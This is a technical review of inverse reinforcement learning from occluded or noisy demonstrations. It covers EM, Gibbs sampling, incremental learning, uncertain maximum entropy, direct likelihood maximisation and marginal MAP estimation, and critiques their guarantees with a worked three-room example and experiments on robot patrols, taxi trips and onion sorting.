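Hidden behaviour is harder to fill in when two demonstrators affect each other. In 2017 Bogert and Doshi, in *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*, returned to the two robots patrolling a hallway, where one stops and the other edges past when they meet. The learner has to consider both robots together. If each has 80 hidden states and four actions, there are 320 possibilities per step for one robot and 102,400 for the pair. Ten hidden steps then allow more than 10⁵⁰ completions. By Bogert and Doshi's formula, this number grows exponentially in the number of robots times the number of steps, though they call the growth doubly exponential in the length of the run. With the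 forward–backward algorithm, computation still grows exponentially with the number of robots, but not with the number of steps.

They replaced the sum with Gibbs sampling, which builds up a collection of plausible completions. The sampler begins by filling every hidden step with a guess. It then goes through the steps again and again, redrawing each hidden state and action given its neighbours. When the robots are apart, it draws a hidden state sₜ with probability proportional to

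T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × π(aₜ | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Each pass produces a complete trajectory, and the learner averages the features of these trajectories instead of summing over all of them.

This sampler can get stuck. A robot can move only to a neighbouring cell, so one state in a guessed path often cannot change while everything around it stays fixed. Bogert and Doshi acknowledge that the sampler may not converge to the right distribution in such cases. They restart it repeatedly and average the results, and also try redrawing several quantities at once, as a block.

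To save more time, they simplified the M-step. The learner uses how often the filled-in trajectories visited each state instead of computing how often the fitted policy would visit it. The fit then compares the patrollers' actions in those states with the policy's, and no longer checks whether the learned reward would lead the patrollers to them.

The learner had 25 minutes to watch the patrol, infer the rewards, plan a route and reach its goal unseen. It could spend at most six of those minutes watching. The sampler that performed best over 230 simulated runs per setting redrew one robot's state and action at a single step as a block. When little of the patrol was visible, this sampler predicted the patrollers' actions more accurately than the other samplers and the visible-states method. The samplers' accuracy converged as visibility improved. Larger blocks, covering both robots or three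 steps, took so long that many runs ended before the learner could act. A block covering both robots for three steps was too slow to test.

The visible-states method still ran out of time least often, since it has nothing to fill in. The exact sum was too large to compute for the patrol, so it is unknown how much accuracy sampling loses there. Bogert compared sampling with the exact sum on the drone problem, using runs of five and six steps, and sampling was faster.

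In ten runs per setting on real robots, success rates after 45 and 180 seconds of watching were close to those in simulation. After 360 seconds, the EM methods did better than in simulation. Bogert and Doshi suspect that the simulator had been taking processor time away from the learner.

### Learning while the patrol continues

Even with sampling, the learner has to refit everything whenever new observations arrive. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion*, divide the work into sessions. Each session starts from the last session's weights, fills in only the new runs, and merges them with a stored average:

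φ̂ = (n × φ̂_old + m × φ̂_new(θ)) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of earlier runs and m is the number of new ones. The learner can then discard the earlier records. It stops when further sessions hardly change the likelihood.

With full observation, storing only the average loses nothing, because it is an ordinary count. Under occlusion, φ̂_old depends on the weights used to fill in the missing behaviour. Those weights may have been poor, and the learner can't redo the filling-in without the records.

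In the three-room example, this can leave the learner stuck at a weight of 0. Suppose each session brings one run and the learner solves each M-step exactly. If the camera sees the demonstrator in room 1 on the first run, which has a probability of 2/7, the stored average is 1 and the weight is 0. Whenever a later record is empty, the learner fills in an average of 1, so the combined average stays at 1 and the weight stays at 0. Restarting from a random weight doesn't help, because the stored average counts for at least half of the total, and 0 is then the only weight at which the combined average matches the model's. A learner that had kept the records could refill them all and, starting from a positive weight, reach ln 2 once it had enough runs.

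The patrol experiments showed no such failure. With two simulated patrollers and 30% or 70% of the patrol visible, the incremental learner was up to four times faster than the batch version, slightly less accurate at first and about as accurate later. Arora and colleagues averaged these results over 100 trials, with one five-step run per session. The learner gets much better records when a patroller keeps coming back into view than when a camera covers only one room of three.

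The time saved mattered because the learner had a time limit. At low visibility, the batch version ran out of time on more than half its attempts. But the incremental learner also did better at full visibility, where it reached the goal unseen on about 65% of runs, while the batch version never exceeded 40% at any visibility. The batch version timed out on only about 10% of runs at full visibility, so timeouts explain less than half of the gap there.

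They also tried an online version of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy directly until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. GAIL matched at most 52% of the patrollers' actions even with full visibility, and occlusion slowed its learning more.

*I2RL*, the journal version by Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2020), adds tests with real robots on a larger map, where the learner saw only 18% of the patrol. The incremental learner's success rate rose to 35%, about ten points above the batch version's. It ran out of time on fewer than 10% of attempts, compared with more than 40% for the batch version.

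### How much the guarantees promise

Incremental IRL also comes with theorems. The main one for occluded data bounds how much worse the learned weights can fit the records than the true weights do. In terms of the average log-likelihood per run,

ℓ(true weights) − ℓ(learned weights) ≤ 4K × ε̄ / (1 − γ),

where K is the number of features, γ is the discount factor, and ε̄ is the average of two error allowances, ε for having finitely many runs and ε_s for drawing finitely many samples. With n runs and n_s samples, the bound holds with probability at least

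1 − 2K exp(−2nε²) − 2K exp(−2n_s ε_s²).

For the patrol, Arora and colleagues take K = 6, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and ε_s = 0.05, and calculate that 239 runs and 957 samples give 80% confidence. Putting the same numbers into the bound gives

4 × 6 × 0.075 / 0.01 = 180.

A bound of 180 is too loose to be useful for five-step runs, because any weights satisfy it. The solver keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, and no feature can total more than 5 over five steps, so the reward of a run lies between 0 and 5. Changing the weights can therefore change ln Z_y and ln Z by at most 5 each, and the log-likelihood by at most 10.

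The cost of a useful bound is easier to see in the preprint by Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which puts the permitted gap directly into the formula. With every step visible, a gap of 1 at 90% confidence requires

n = 2K² ln(2K/0.1) / (1 − γ)² ≈ 3.4 million runs.

A more serious problem is in the proof for occluded data. It treats the difference between the filled-in average and the fully observed one as sampling error, which shrinks as the learner draws more samples. But the samples come from the model being fitted, so drawing more of them doesn't correct an error in that model. In the three rooms, a learner with a weight of −ln 2 could draw a million completions and get a very precise average of 4/7, when the true average is 10/7.

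The experiments do not clearly meet some of the theorems' other assumptions. The theorems require independent runs, but the journal article acknowledges that sessions cut from one continuous patrol may not be independent. They also assume that the true weights lie between 0 and 1, but the patrollers on the largest map had a weight of −1 for being in a room. The likelihood is guaranteed to rise from one session to the next only once the old runs far outnumber the new ones. The result that the average loss over all sessions shrinks to zero applies only under full observation.

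### Later work

In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, from the same group, later extended the incremental method to records from noisy sensors, whose observation model the learner has to estimate. Arora notes in *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations* that most research on online learning still assumes complete and noise-free data. Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to use hidden-data EM to infer rewards or to try to replace it, so most of the experimental evidence for it still comes from the drone, the 24 balls and the hallway patrols.

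## Learning from noisy sensors with a known observation model

The EM methods in the drone, clay-ball and hallway tests treat whatever the learner observed as exact. A microphone or a radio receiver gives the learner a reading at every step, but the readings are noisy. If the learner knows the observation model O(y | x), it can use Bayes' rule to compute how probable each trajectory is given the recorded readings. Researchers have formulated this idea in three ways since 2016. The algorithms are nearly the same, but the optimization problems behind them accept different solutions.

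### Listening to a patrol

Shahryari and Doshi gave the hidden learner in the hallway a microphone. Sound intensity falls with the square of distance, so one reading indicates how far away the patroller is but not which way it is heading. Comparing two consecutive readings would reveal the direction. But each record would then depend on two steps, and the observation model could no longer treat the steps separately. They therefore treat the sound within a single step as a curve. If the patroller moves in a straight line at constant speed, its squared distance is quadratic in time, and the intensity follows

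f(t) = k / (at² + bt + c).

The learner fits this curve to whatever samples it collected during the step and uses the fitted numbers as the record. A rising curve means the patroller is approaching.

Their program maximises the entropy of records and trajectories together:

maximise −Σ P(x, y) ln P(x, y)

subject to the usual match between the model's feature average and the filled-in one. As in the earlier EM methods, they drop the awkward term from the derivative, which leaves

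P(x, y) ≈ exp(θ·φ(x)) / η(θ),

where η(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The right-hand side doesn't contain y. In the three rooms, a run that ended in room 0 would be as likely to make the microphone report "far" as "near", although the microphone is right 80% of the time. The two-page published version computes the E-step from this formula. Taken literally, that makes every reading worthless, and the learner would keep whatever weight it started with. The longer version uses Bayes' rule with the real observation model instead.

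Bogert and colleagues object that the model is hard to interpret, because the joint distribution is log-linear and the distribution over trajectories is not. The three rooms show what can go wrong. If the observation model is fixed, the entropy of the pairs equals the entropy of the trajectories plus the average entropy of the readings. Maximising the total gives

P(x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x) + h(x)),

where h(x) is the entropy of the readings that trajectory x produces. For the 80% microphone, h is 0.50 in rooms 0 and 2. In room 1, where the camera is always right, h is 0. A demonstrator with no preference (θ = 0) should use each room a third of the time, but this model puts 38% of its runs in room 0, 38% in room 2 and only 23% in room 1. It favours the rooms that the learner's equipment reads badly, which a demonstrator has no reason to do.

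The experiments compared the EM method with a baseline that picks the most likely state and action at each step and ignores how the steps connect. In one simulation the learner could only listen to a drone's propellers as it guarded a corridor. Both methods got worse as noise increased, especially the baseline. In the hallway the learner used a range finder when the patroller was in sight and the microphone when it wasn't. It had 30 minutes to learn the patrol and reach its goal unseen. Shahryari (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning under noisy observations (Robust-IRL)*, reports the simulations more fully. With a signal-to-noise ratio above 25, the baseline succeeded more often than the EM method. The baseline makes few errors when there is little noise, and it is faster, which may have helped under a time limit. The EM method did better at higher noise, and it did best with both sensors,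 even when the sound was very noisy.

On real robots, the EM method succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, the baseline in 4, and a learner that attacked at a random time in 1. Ten runs are too few to show that the EM method is better than the baseline. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. The EM method's advantage over attacking at a random time is much clearer.

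### Entropy over trajectories alone

Bogert and colleagues took the readings out of the model in 2022, on the ground that they concern the learner's equipment and not the demonstrator. They call the result the principle of uncertain maximum entropy:

maximise −Σₓ P(x) ln P(x)

subject to Σₓ P(x) φ(x) = Σ_y P̃(y) Σₓ P(x | y) φ(x) and Σₓ P(x) = 1,

where P(x | y) comes from Bayes' rule with the fixed observation model. They again drop a term to get a log-linear model and solve for the weights with EM. The observation model affects only the E-step. It doesn't depend on θ, so it contributes a constant to the quantity that the M-step maximises, and the M-step is ordinary maximum entropy fitting. A learner with a better microphone fills in the averages differently and then fits them in the same way.

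The program reduces to ordinary maximum entropy when each record is consistent with only one trajectory, and to latent maximum entropy when each record shows part of the trajectory exactly and nothing of the rest. Neither of these earlier principles covers a noisy sensor, such as a microphone that is usually but not always right.

Bogert and colleagues argue that the method is correct with unlimited data by replacing P̃(y) with P(y) and showing that the two sides of the constraint then agree. This is an advantage over decoding, where the true distribution generally violates the constraint no matter how much data the learner has. But the argument shows only that the truth is one solution, and with the camera alone, −ln 2 and 0 are also solutions.

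A weak microphone makes the gap plainer, because there the records do determine the answer. Suppose the microphone is right 55% of the time. The observation matrix is still invertible, so only one distribution over the rooms reproduces the long-run records. The microphone reports "far" on

0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.53

of the unseen runs. Now take a weight of about −0.60. The model gives room 2 a probability of 0.268 after "far" and 0.197 after "near", so the filled-in average is

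2/7 + 10/7 × (0.53 × 0.268 + 0.47 × 0.197) ≈ 0.621.

The model's average is also 0.621, so the constraint holds. EM converges to this weight from any starting value below about −0.11. The weight has the wrong sign, and more data would not change it.

Among the solutions found from different restarts, an earlier version of the paper by Bogert and Kothe keeps the one with the highest entropy, as the 2016 method for hidden data did. In this example, that is the false solution, because the entropy is 0.988 at −0.60 and 0.956 at the true weight. Choosing the solution with the highest likelihood would give ln 2, the only weight that reproduces the records. The false solution disappears once the microphone is right about 57% of the time.

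### Tracking a fugitive by radio

Bogert and colleagues tested the principle, adapted to maximum causal entropy, on the fugitive with the hidden tracker. The fugitive can start in any of the 11 places, and the learner must infer from the tower's readings which of two safe houses is the goal. A reading usually indicates the right place or one near it when noise is low, but could indicate almost any place when noise is high.

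They compared five learners by inverse learning error, over 800 trials with low noise and 160 with high noise. One was a control that received the fugitive's true trajectories. The others had only the readings:

| Learner | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the likeliest place for each reading | Never improves | Hardly improves after the first few runs |
| Discards missed pings | Stops improving very soon | Hardly improves after the first few runs |
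| Discards missed pings, then fills the gaps with EM | Improves, then levels off at a fairly high error | Hardly improves after the first few runs |
| Uncertain maximum entropy | Learns accurately | Learns accurately |

The third learner makes two mistakes. It treats every ping it receives as exact, and it treats a missed ping as uninformative, although the tower misses more pings from behind the mountains. The experiment doesn't show how much each mistake affects the results. Testing a learner that included "no ping" in its observation model but treated the other readings as exact would have separated the two effects.

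The first learner is also a weak baseline. Bogert and colleagues call it an unrealistic worst case, because it decodes every missed ping as the wrong safe house. A fairer decoder would look for the most likely whole path, using the rule that the fugitive moves only between neighbouring places. The successful learner had the exact observation model that generated the readings, which is rarely available outside a simulation.

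Nobody in this comparison tried inverting the observation model. With 12 readings for 11 places, the tower's records probably determine how often the fugitive is in each place. If the reward depends only on place, a learner could then compute the feature averages one step at a time, without filling anything in. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) takes a related approach, estimating the averages from the observation model and the system's known dynamics together. Inverse optimal control is control engineers' term for inferring the cost that an expert minimises. The paper uses the generalised method of moments, which looks for values that come as close as possible to satisfying equations that should hold on average.

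### Requiring the model to reproduce the records

In 2023 Bogert and Kothe published a version of the principle that they have since rewritten. The current version describes the sensor as a communication channel. The demonstrator sends a message (the trajectory), the world encodes it in some physical form, and the learner receives a possibly garbled signal. In the notation used so far, the program is:

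maximise −Σₓ P(x) ln P(x)

subject to P being log-linear in the features, and Σₓ O(y | x) P(x) = P̃(y) for every record y.

The second constraint, which is new, requires the model to predict each kind of record as often as the learner received it. The 2022 program only required the model to agree with its own filled-in averages, which allowed solutions that mispredict the records. The new constraint rules these out. For example, with the camera alone, a weight of 0 predicts a sighting on 1/3 of runs instead of 2/7. With the 55% microphone, the weight of −0.60 predicts "far" on 47% of unseen runs instead of 53%.

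The log-linear form has also changed from an approximation, which made the derivative manageable in the 2022 work, to a stated assumption about the demonstrator. Bogert and Kothe explain why the program needs this assumption. A learner could first find the highest-entropy distribution that reproduces the records and then fit the features to it, but the fitted model would generally no longer reproduce the records. With the camera alone, the first step gives (5/14, 2/7, 5/14), which has an average of 1. The second step turns this into the uniform distribution, which changes the middle probability from 2/7 to 1/3.

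With a finite sample, it may be impossible to match the records exactly. No log-linear model of the three rooms puts more than a third of the runs in room 1, so the program has no solution if the camera sees the demonstrator there on four runs out of ten. Bogert and Kothe offer a relaxed version for small samples. They also describe an older approach, by John Skilling and R. K. Bryan, that accepts any distribution within the expected sampling error. If the uniform distribution is within that error, the learner chooses it and concludes that the data were insufficient. In the three rooms, 1/3 lies within two standard errors of 2/7 until the learner has about 360 runs, so a cautious learner would report no preference until then. After that, a learner with only the camera would learn the strength of the preference but not its direction.

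An earlier version of the paper looked for "degenerate" solutions, which satisfy the filled-in constraint without reproducing the records. It gives one example, with three states and four readings, in which the model predicts the first reading on 20.8% of runs although it occurred on only 10.5%. In this example,

Σ_y P̃(y) O(y | x) / P(y) = 1 for every state x,

so the constraint holds whatever the features are. Bogert and Kothe then examined 2,920 results from random problems and found no other case.

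A short argument explains why such cases are rare. Suppose that some distribution P* really did produce the record frequencies. Multiplying the equation by P*(x) and adding up over x gives

Σ_y P̃(y)² / P(y) = 1,

but this sum is always greater than 1 unless P(y) = P̃(y) for every record. A degenerate solution of this kind can therefore exist only when no distribution fits the frequencies, because of sampling error or a wrong observation model. In the published example the sum is 1.08.

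The false solutions in the three rooms are of a different kind, which the search would not have counted. At θ = 0 with the camera alone, the left-hand side of the equation for each state is 15/14 for rooms 0 and 2 and 6/7 for room 1, instead of the required 1. The learner checks only the average room number, where the excess and the shortfall cancel.

### Tests on random problems

Bogert and Kothe ran their method on many small random problems for which they knew the true distribution. About 57% of runs gave nearly exact results and the other 43% or so did worse, so a single average would describe neither group well.

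The earlier version of the paper reports its own random tests, with ten possible outcomes, 5 to 100 kinds of reading, and 5 to 100 features, each equal to 1 for about a quarter of the outcomes. The learner received up to about a million readings. Decoding again levelled off at a high error. With 20 kinds of reading, EM and a two-step method came closer to the truth than any other method except the controls with perfect knowledge.

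The two-step method, which first finds the highest-entropy distribution matching the records and then fits the features, did about as well as EM with up to 20 kinds of reading. With 50 or 100 kinds it got much worse, and at 100 it was about as inaccurate as with five. EM remained accurate. The two-step method probably failed because sampled frequencies over 100 kinds of reading almost never match any distribution over ten outcomes exactly, so its first step usually has no solution. EM finds the most likely fit and doesn't need an exact match.

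One way these settings are easier than the three rooms is that they have 20 or more random features and only ten outcomes. A log-linear model can then almost always represent any distribution that gives every outcome some probability. When it can, assuming a log-linear form rules out none of these distributions, and what is learned depends only on the records. IRL, by contrast, usually has a handful of features and an enormous number of trajectories.

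EM started with weights between −0.01 and 0.01 and stopped once a round changed them by less than 0.001. With these settings, a learner using only the camera would stop after its first step. It is unclear whether early stopping accounts for any of the 43% in the later tests.

### Whether the solution is unique

Bogert and Kothe state as a theorem that their program is convex, and as a corollary that its solution is unique. If this were true, it would be the most useful result in the paper, because the solution found would not depend on the starting weight or on a rule for choosing among restarts.

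The three-room example with only the camera is a counterexample. The true distribution, (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), and its mirror image, (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), are log-linear with weights ln 2 and −ln 2, and both put 2/7 of the runs in room 1. They are the only distributions that satisfy every constraint, and they have the same entropy, so the program has two solutions, which imply opposite rewards.

In a convex program, the midpoint of two acceptable distributions would be acceptable too. Here the midpoint is (5/14, 2/7, 5/14). It reproduces the camera's records, but a log-linear model of the rooms must satisfy p₁² = p₀p₂, and for the midpoint

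p₁² = 4/49 ≈ 0.082, while p₀p₂ = 25/196 ≈ 0.128.

The mistake in the proof is the step where Bogert and Kothe argue that the log-linear models form a convex set because they are the solutions of a convex program. The solutions of one convex program do form a convex set, but the log-linear models solve a family of programs, one for each possible feature average. Each program has one solution, and together these solutions form a curve. The set of distributions that reproduce the records is convex, as the paper says, but a convex set, such as a straight line, can cross a curve more than once.

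The paper's example, with three outcomes and two signals, doesn't reveal the problem because its only feature is 1 for the first outcome and 0 for the other two. A log-linear model with this feature can give the first outcome any probability, but must split the rest equally between the other two. As the first outcome's probability varies, the distribution moves along a straight line through the triangle of possible distributions, and the line of distributions that match the records crosses it once. The same would happen with any single feature that takes only two values. The room number takes three values, so the distributions the model can produce form a curve instead of a straight line.

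An appendix to the current version describes the program that the algorithm solves as "non-convex". The program's outer level chooses the feature averages, and its inner level finds the maximum entropy model for them. Another appendix makes a claim about EM started from the uniform distribution. In the three rooms with only the camera, EM started this way stays at a weight of 0, so it misses both solutions and fails to reproduce the records.

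Another of the paper's results still holds, though it can mislead. The true distribution satisfies all the constraints, so its entropy can't exceed that of the solution. Bogert and Kothe infer that the information the sensor has lost is at most the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among the distributions that qualify. In the three rooms, both candidates have the same entropy, so this bound is zero, even though the camera's data can't show whether the demonstrator prefers high-numbered or low-numbered rooms.

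### Adding a second sensor

The channel formulation makes it easy to combine sensors. If two sensors observe the same run and their errors are independent once the trajectory is fixed, the learner multiplies their observation models:

O(y₁, y₂ | x) = O₁(y₁ | x) × O₂(y₂ | x).

If two channels record different runs by the same demonstrator, the learner keeps the records separate and requires the model to reproduce both sets. In the random tests, Bogert and Kothe found that a second channel improved the results.

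How much a second sensor helps depends on what the first leaves undetermined. A second camera over room 1 would make the estimate of 2/7 more precise but would not help choose between ln 2 and −ln 2. A camera over room 0 would detect the demonstrator on 1/7 of its runs, leaving 4/7 for room 2. Together, these rates determine the preference without any assumption about its form. The two cameras don't need to record the same runs, so they can be used on different days.

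When the first sensor already determines the answer, a second reduces the cost of noise. By inversion, a learner with the camera and one 80% microphone needs about 3.4 times as many runs as a learner that sees every room. With a second, independent microphone it can average the two corrected scores, which halves the variance that the microphones contribute:

26/49 + ½ × 1.27 ≈ 1.17, instead of 26/49 + 1.27 ≈ 1.80.

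The factor falls to about 2.2.

### When the observation model is wrong

Everything so far gives the learner the true observation model. Suppose instead that it believes the microphone is right 90% of the time when the real figure is 80%. The microphone still reports "far" on 0.68 of the unseen runs. Inverting with the wrong reliability gives a room 2 share of

(0.68 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.725

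instead of 0.8. The average comes to 1.321, and the fitted weight is about 0.50 instead of 0.69. Other beliefs about the microphone lead to other weights:

| Assumed reliability | Share in room 2 | Average | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.950 | 1.643 | 1.17 |
| 80% (correct) | 0.800 | 1.429 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.725 | 1.321 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.680 | 1.257 | 0.40 |

The last row is the same as decoding, which trusts the sensor completely. If the learner assumes a reliability below 68%, the inversion gives a share above 1, which is impossible, so the learner can tell that the assumption is wrong. Assuming too high a reliability is harder to notice because the resulting share is always plausible.

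EM is hardly safer, converging to a weight of about 0.51 with the same mistaken 90%. The camera's records move the weight slightly closer to the true value because they don't depend on the microphone.

The learner can also use the camera to detect the mistake. Only the weights ln 2 and −ln 2 reproduce the camera's sighting rate of 2/7. With ln 2, a 90% accurate microphone should report "far" on 74% of the unseen runs, and with −ln 2 on 26%. The observed 68% fits neither, so Bogert and Kothe's program has no solution even with unlimited data, and the learner can infer that either the observation model or the log-linear form is wrong. The 2022 program would return 0.51 with no sign of a problem. But the mismatch is small. The best fit predicts a sighting on 30.6% of runs instead of 28.6%, and a standard test at the 5% level would need about 1,700 runs to have an even chance of rejecting that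 fit.

The assumption that the microphones err independently can also fail. Suppose both pick up the same echo, so that they always agree and are right 80% of the time. A learner that multiplies their observation models then counts each reading twice. It assigns "far" from both microphones a probability of 0.64 in room 2 and 0.04 in room 0, and the share that best explains the readings is 0.704. The fitted weight is about 0.45, which is further from the truth than with one microphone. Averaging the two corrected scores would still give the right answer in the long run, since it needs only each microphone's own reliability. A learner could also notice that the microphones never disagree, whereas independent ones would disagree on 32% of the unseen runs.

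The learner often has to measure the observation model. A camera can produce too many possible images to list the probability of each, so Bogert suggests treating a trained classifier's output as the reading and using its error rates on labelled examples as the observation model. Bogert and Kothe test this in an earlier version of their paper, on images of five coloured circles, each in one of five sizes. Circles drawn later can cover earlier ones. A neural network estimates the sizes, and the learner has to recover how common each size is.

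Bogert and Kothe ran the network on 10,000 new images with known sizes and recorded how often it gave each answer for each true size. This table serves as the observation model. Unlike the network's probabilities for a single image, it doesn't depend on how common each size was in the test images, so the learner can use it on a population with different proportions. EM with the measured table had a much lower error than averaging the network's outputs. They also tried the exact observation model, but only on 20 populations because it took so long to compute. With that model, EM did about as well as a learner that received the true sizes. With the measured table, the error levelled off above zero however many images the learner received. They attribute the remaining error to errors in the network's predictions, in the table, or in both.

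## Summing out or sampling the hidden part

EM fills in the averages, refits the weights and starts again. A learner can avoid this alternation by taking the likelihood of the records as its objective and raising it directly. For each record it computes

ln P_θ(y) = ln Σₓ O(y | x) P_θ(x),

adds up the results, and moves θ in whichever direction increases the total. No step of this procedure computes an empirical feature average.

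The model still fills in the hidden parts, but within the sum over possible trajectories. By Fisher's identity, the gradient of the log-likelihood weights each possible trajectory by its probability given the record, as an E-step would. For example, when the middle step of the delivery robot's trip B is hidden, the first of the two policies considered earlier still gives the path through the wet patch a weight of 0.625. Direct maximisation and EM therefore have the same stationary points when they use the same model of the demonstrator.

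Direct maximisation can be faster than EM. In the three rooms with the camera alone, Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the likelihood as well as its slope, goes from 0.5 to 0.848, 0.715 and 0.694 in three steps. EM was still at 0.629 after ten rounds. From −0.5, Newton's method reaches −ln 2 just as quickly. But it needs safeguards, because the likelihood curves upward near zero. A plain Newton step from 0.3 lands at about −0.39, on the wrong side of zero.

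### Gaps in taxi journeys

Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, maximised the likelihood directly for drivers whose GPS signal drops out. Each dropout leaves an unknown number of links missing between two road links, u and v. Computing the likelihood requires the total probability of all routes from u to v, and there are far too many to list.

Linear equations give the total without a list. Let n(s) be the expected number of times that a driver who starts at u and follows the current policy visits link s. Then

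n(s) = [1 if s = u] + Σ_s′ n(s′) Σₐ π_θ(a | s′) T(s | s′, a),

with one equation for each link. If a driver can't pass v twice, n(v) is the probability of getting from u to v. The policy π_θ appears in every equation, so the learner is again using the model it is fitting to fill the gap.

For the delivery robot, which starts in the hall and ends its trip at the dock, the equations are

n(hall) = 1 + 0.6 × n(hall) = 2.5
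n(wet) = 0.2 × n(hall) = 0.5
n(dock) = 0.2 × n(hall) + n(wet) = 1.

The robot is certain to reach the dock eventually, as it would be under any policy that always ends there, so a gap of unknown length that runs up to the dock gives no information about the reward. Only gaps that end partway through a trip are informative.

The coefficients of these equations depend on the policy, which depends on the driver's destination but not on where the gap is. The learner can therefore factorise the matrix once per destination and reuse the factorisation for every gap. With K features and D destinations, Mai and colleagues count (K + 1)(1 + D) linear systems, however many gaps the data contain. Four features and 100 destinations would need 505. Each extra gap still adds a column to the right-hand side, but solving for it takes little computation after the factorisation.

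In their 2022 conference paper *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, Suresh and Doshi object that the method requires a network without cycles. They are partly right. Mai and colleagues show that the policy can also be computed if the reward for every move is negative enough. But if a driver can circle back through v, n(v) is the expected number of visits and may exceed 1. To get the probability of ever reaching v, the learner has to divide n(v) by the expected number of visits for a driver who starts there. The equations that Mai and colleagues give for a single gap have another problem with cycles, because they fix n(u) at 1 and so leave out routes that return to the start. For the delivery robot, which can stay in the hall, they would give 0.4 as the probability of reaching the dock. The version for many gaps, which the experiments used, doesn't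 have this problem.

The experiments used 1,832 taxi trips on a network of 7,288 links, with features for left turns, U-turns, travel time and the connections between links. With complete data, computing the likelihood and its gradient took 1.50 seconds by linear equations and 96.1 seconds by the usual iterative method. The two methods fit the data almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −2646.0 and −2646.1, although one of the four weights was −20.2 in the first and −21.4 in the second. This difference has little effect because either weight rules out the behaviour almost completely.

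Mai and colleagues then deleted one continuous stretch from each trip and measured how well the learned weights explained the complete trips. They compared their method with one that used only the connected segments and with two versions of EM. To save time, they limited EM to routes of up to five or eight steps across a gap and dropped any gap that no such route could bridge.

When each link had less than a 40% chance of being missing, the methods performed about equally well. As the chance approached 90%, the linear equations did best, and EM did worse than ignoring the gaps. At 90%, a trip of 22 links loses 18 on average, so EM's list of possible routes was often empty or contained only routes that were too short. This is a weakness of the shortened lists, since EM could have used the same linear equations to compute its averages exactly. Each trip had at most one gap, so the experiment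 tests longer gaps but provides little evidence about more numerous ones.

*Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations* (2022) later addressed the problem in transport research, where route choice models have much the same mathematical form. It tested both EM and direct computation of the likelihood on data from a real network.

### Adding a prior over rewards

Suresh and Doshi allow for noisy readings as well as gaps, and they add a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that the learner holds before seeing any records. Their learner looks for the most probable weights given both:

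maximise Σ_y ln [Σₓ O(y | x) P_θ(x)] + ln P(θ),

where the outer sum runs over the demonstrations. This is marginal maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. "Marginal" refers to summing out the hidden trajectory, and "a posteriori" means after seeing the data. The demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the long-run value of an action and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best one.

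Their algorithm also sums over the readings that the camera would have produced during the occluded steps, after searching from both ends of the gap to narrow down the candidates. In the worst case, the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with half the length of the gap. But this extra sum is unnecessary. Whatever the demonstrator was doing, the probabilities of all possible readings add up to 1, so the occluded readings drop out of the formula. The forward–backward algorithm could then handle the gap with much less computation.

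The same cancellation shows that the formula assumes a reading missing because of occlusion gives no information about where the demonstrator was. This is reasonable when a passing worker blocks the camera, but less so when a fugitive disappears under trees.

The first test was a version of the fugitive problem on a four-by-four grid, with ten runs per batch. The marginal MAP learner had a much lower inverse learning error than a version of EM with the same observation model, especially at 30% noise, though EM was slightly faster. A MAP learner that ignored both the noise and the gaps did worst.

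In the second test, a person sorted onions on a conveyor belt and a robot arm learned from 12 recordings, each about 135 steps long. The learner's camera system misread the scene about 30% of the time, and people walking past blocked about four steps per recording. Marginal MAP again had the lower error, and this time it was more than ten times faster than EM. The arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy:

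| | Marginal MAP | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 of 30 | 16 of 25 |
| Good onions left on the conveyor | 18 of 20 | 15 of 25 |
| Correct overall | 41 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 5% of the time. The camera could also misclassify onions during sorting, so the table doesn't show whether poor results came from the policy or from the camera's errors.

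It is also unclear why marginal MAP did better. Besides handling the hidden steps differently from EM, it used a prior and a different model of how the demonstrator chooses. Suresh and Doshi did not test marginal MAP with a flat prior, or EM with the same prior, so the results can't show how much summing out the hidden steps contributed.

In the fugitive test, the prior for each weight was a Gaussian with mean −1 and variance 0.5. The learned weights for the two places the fugitive avoided were −0.72 and −0.84. The paper gives the true values as −0.5 and −1, but the comparison it reports matches only if the first is −0.1. Either way, the learned weight for the first place lies between the true value and the prior mean. The learned weights imply that the fugitive disliked the two places about equally, but the true weight for the second place was at least twice as large in magnitude as the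 first.

When the records can't distinguish between two rewards, the prior chooses. In the three rooms with the camera alone, ln 2 and −ln 2 give the records equal likelihoods, so their posterior odds are the same as their prior odds. With the Gaussian prior from the fugitive test, ln P(θ) is −(θ + 1)² plus a constant, and the log of the odds in favour of −ln 2 is

(1 + ln 2)² − (1 − ln 2)² = 4 ln 2.

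The odds are therefore 2⁴, or 16 to 1, in favour of the wrong sign, no matter how many runs the camera records. A prior with mean +1 would give the same odds in favour of the right sign.

The prior makes the starting weight matter less. With fewer than about 230 runs that match the long-run frequencies, the posterior has a single peak, so the learner reaches the same answer from any starting weight. With 100 runs, that peak is at about −0.75, so every learner wrongly infers that the demonstrator prefers low-numbered rooms. With more than about 230 runs, a second peak appears at a positive weight, and the starting weight matters again.

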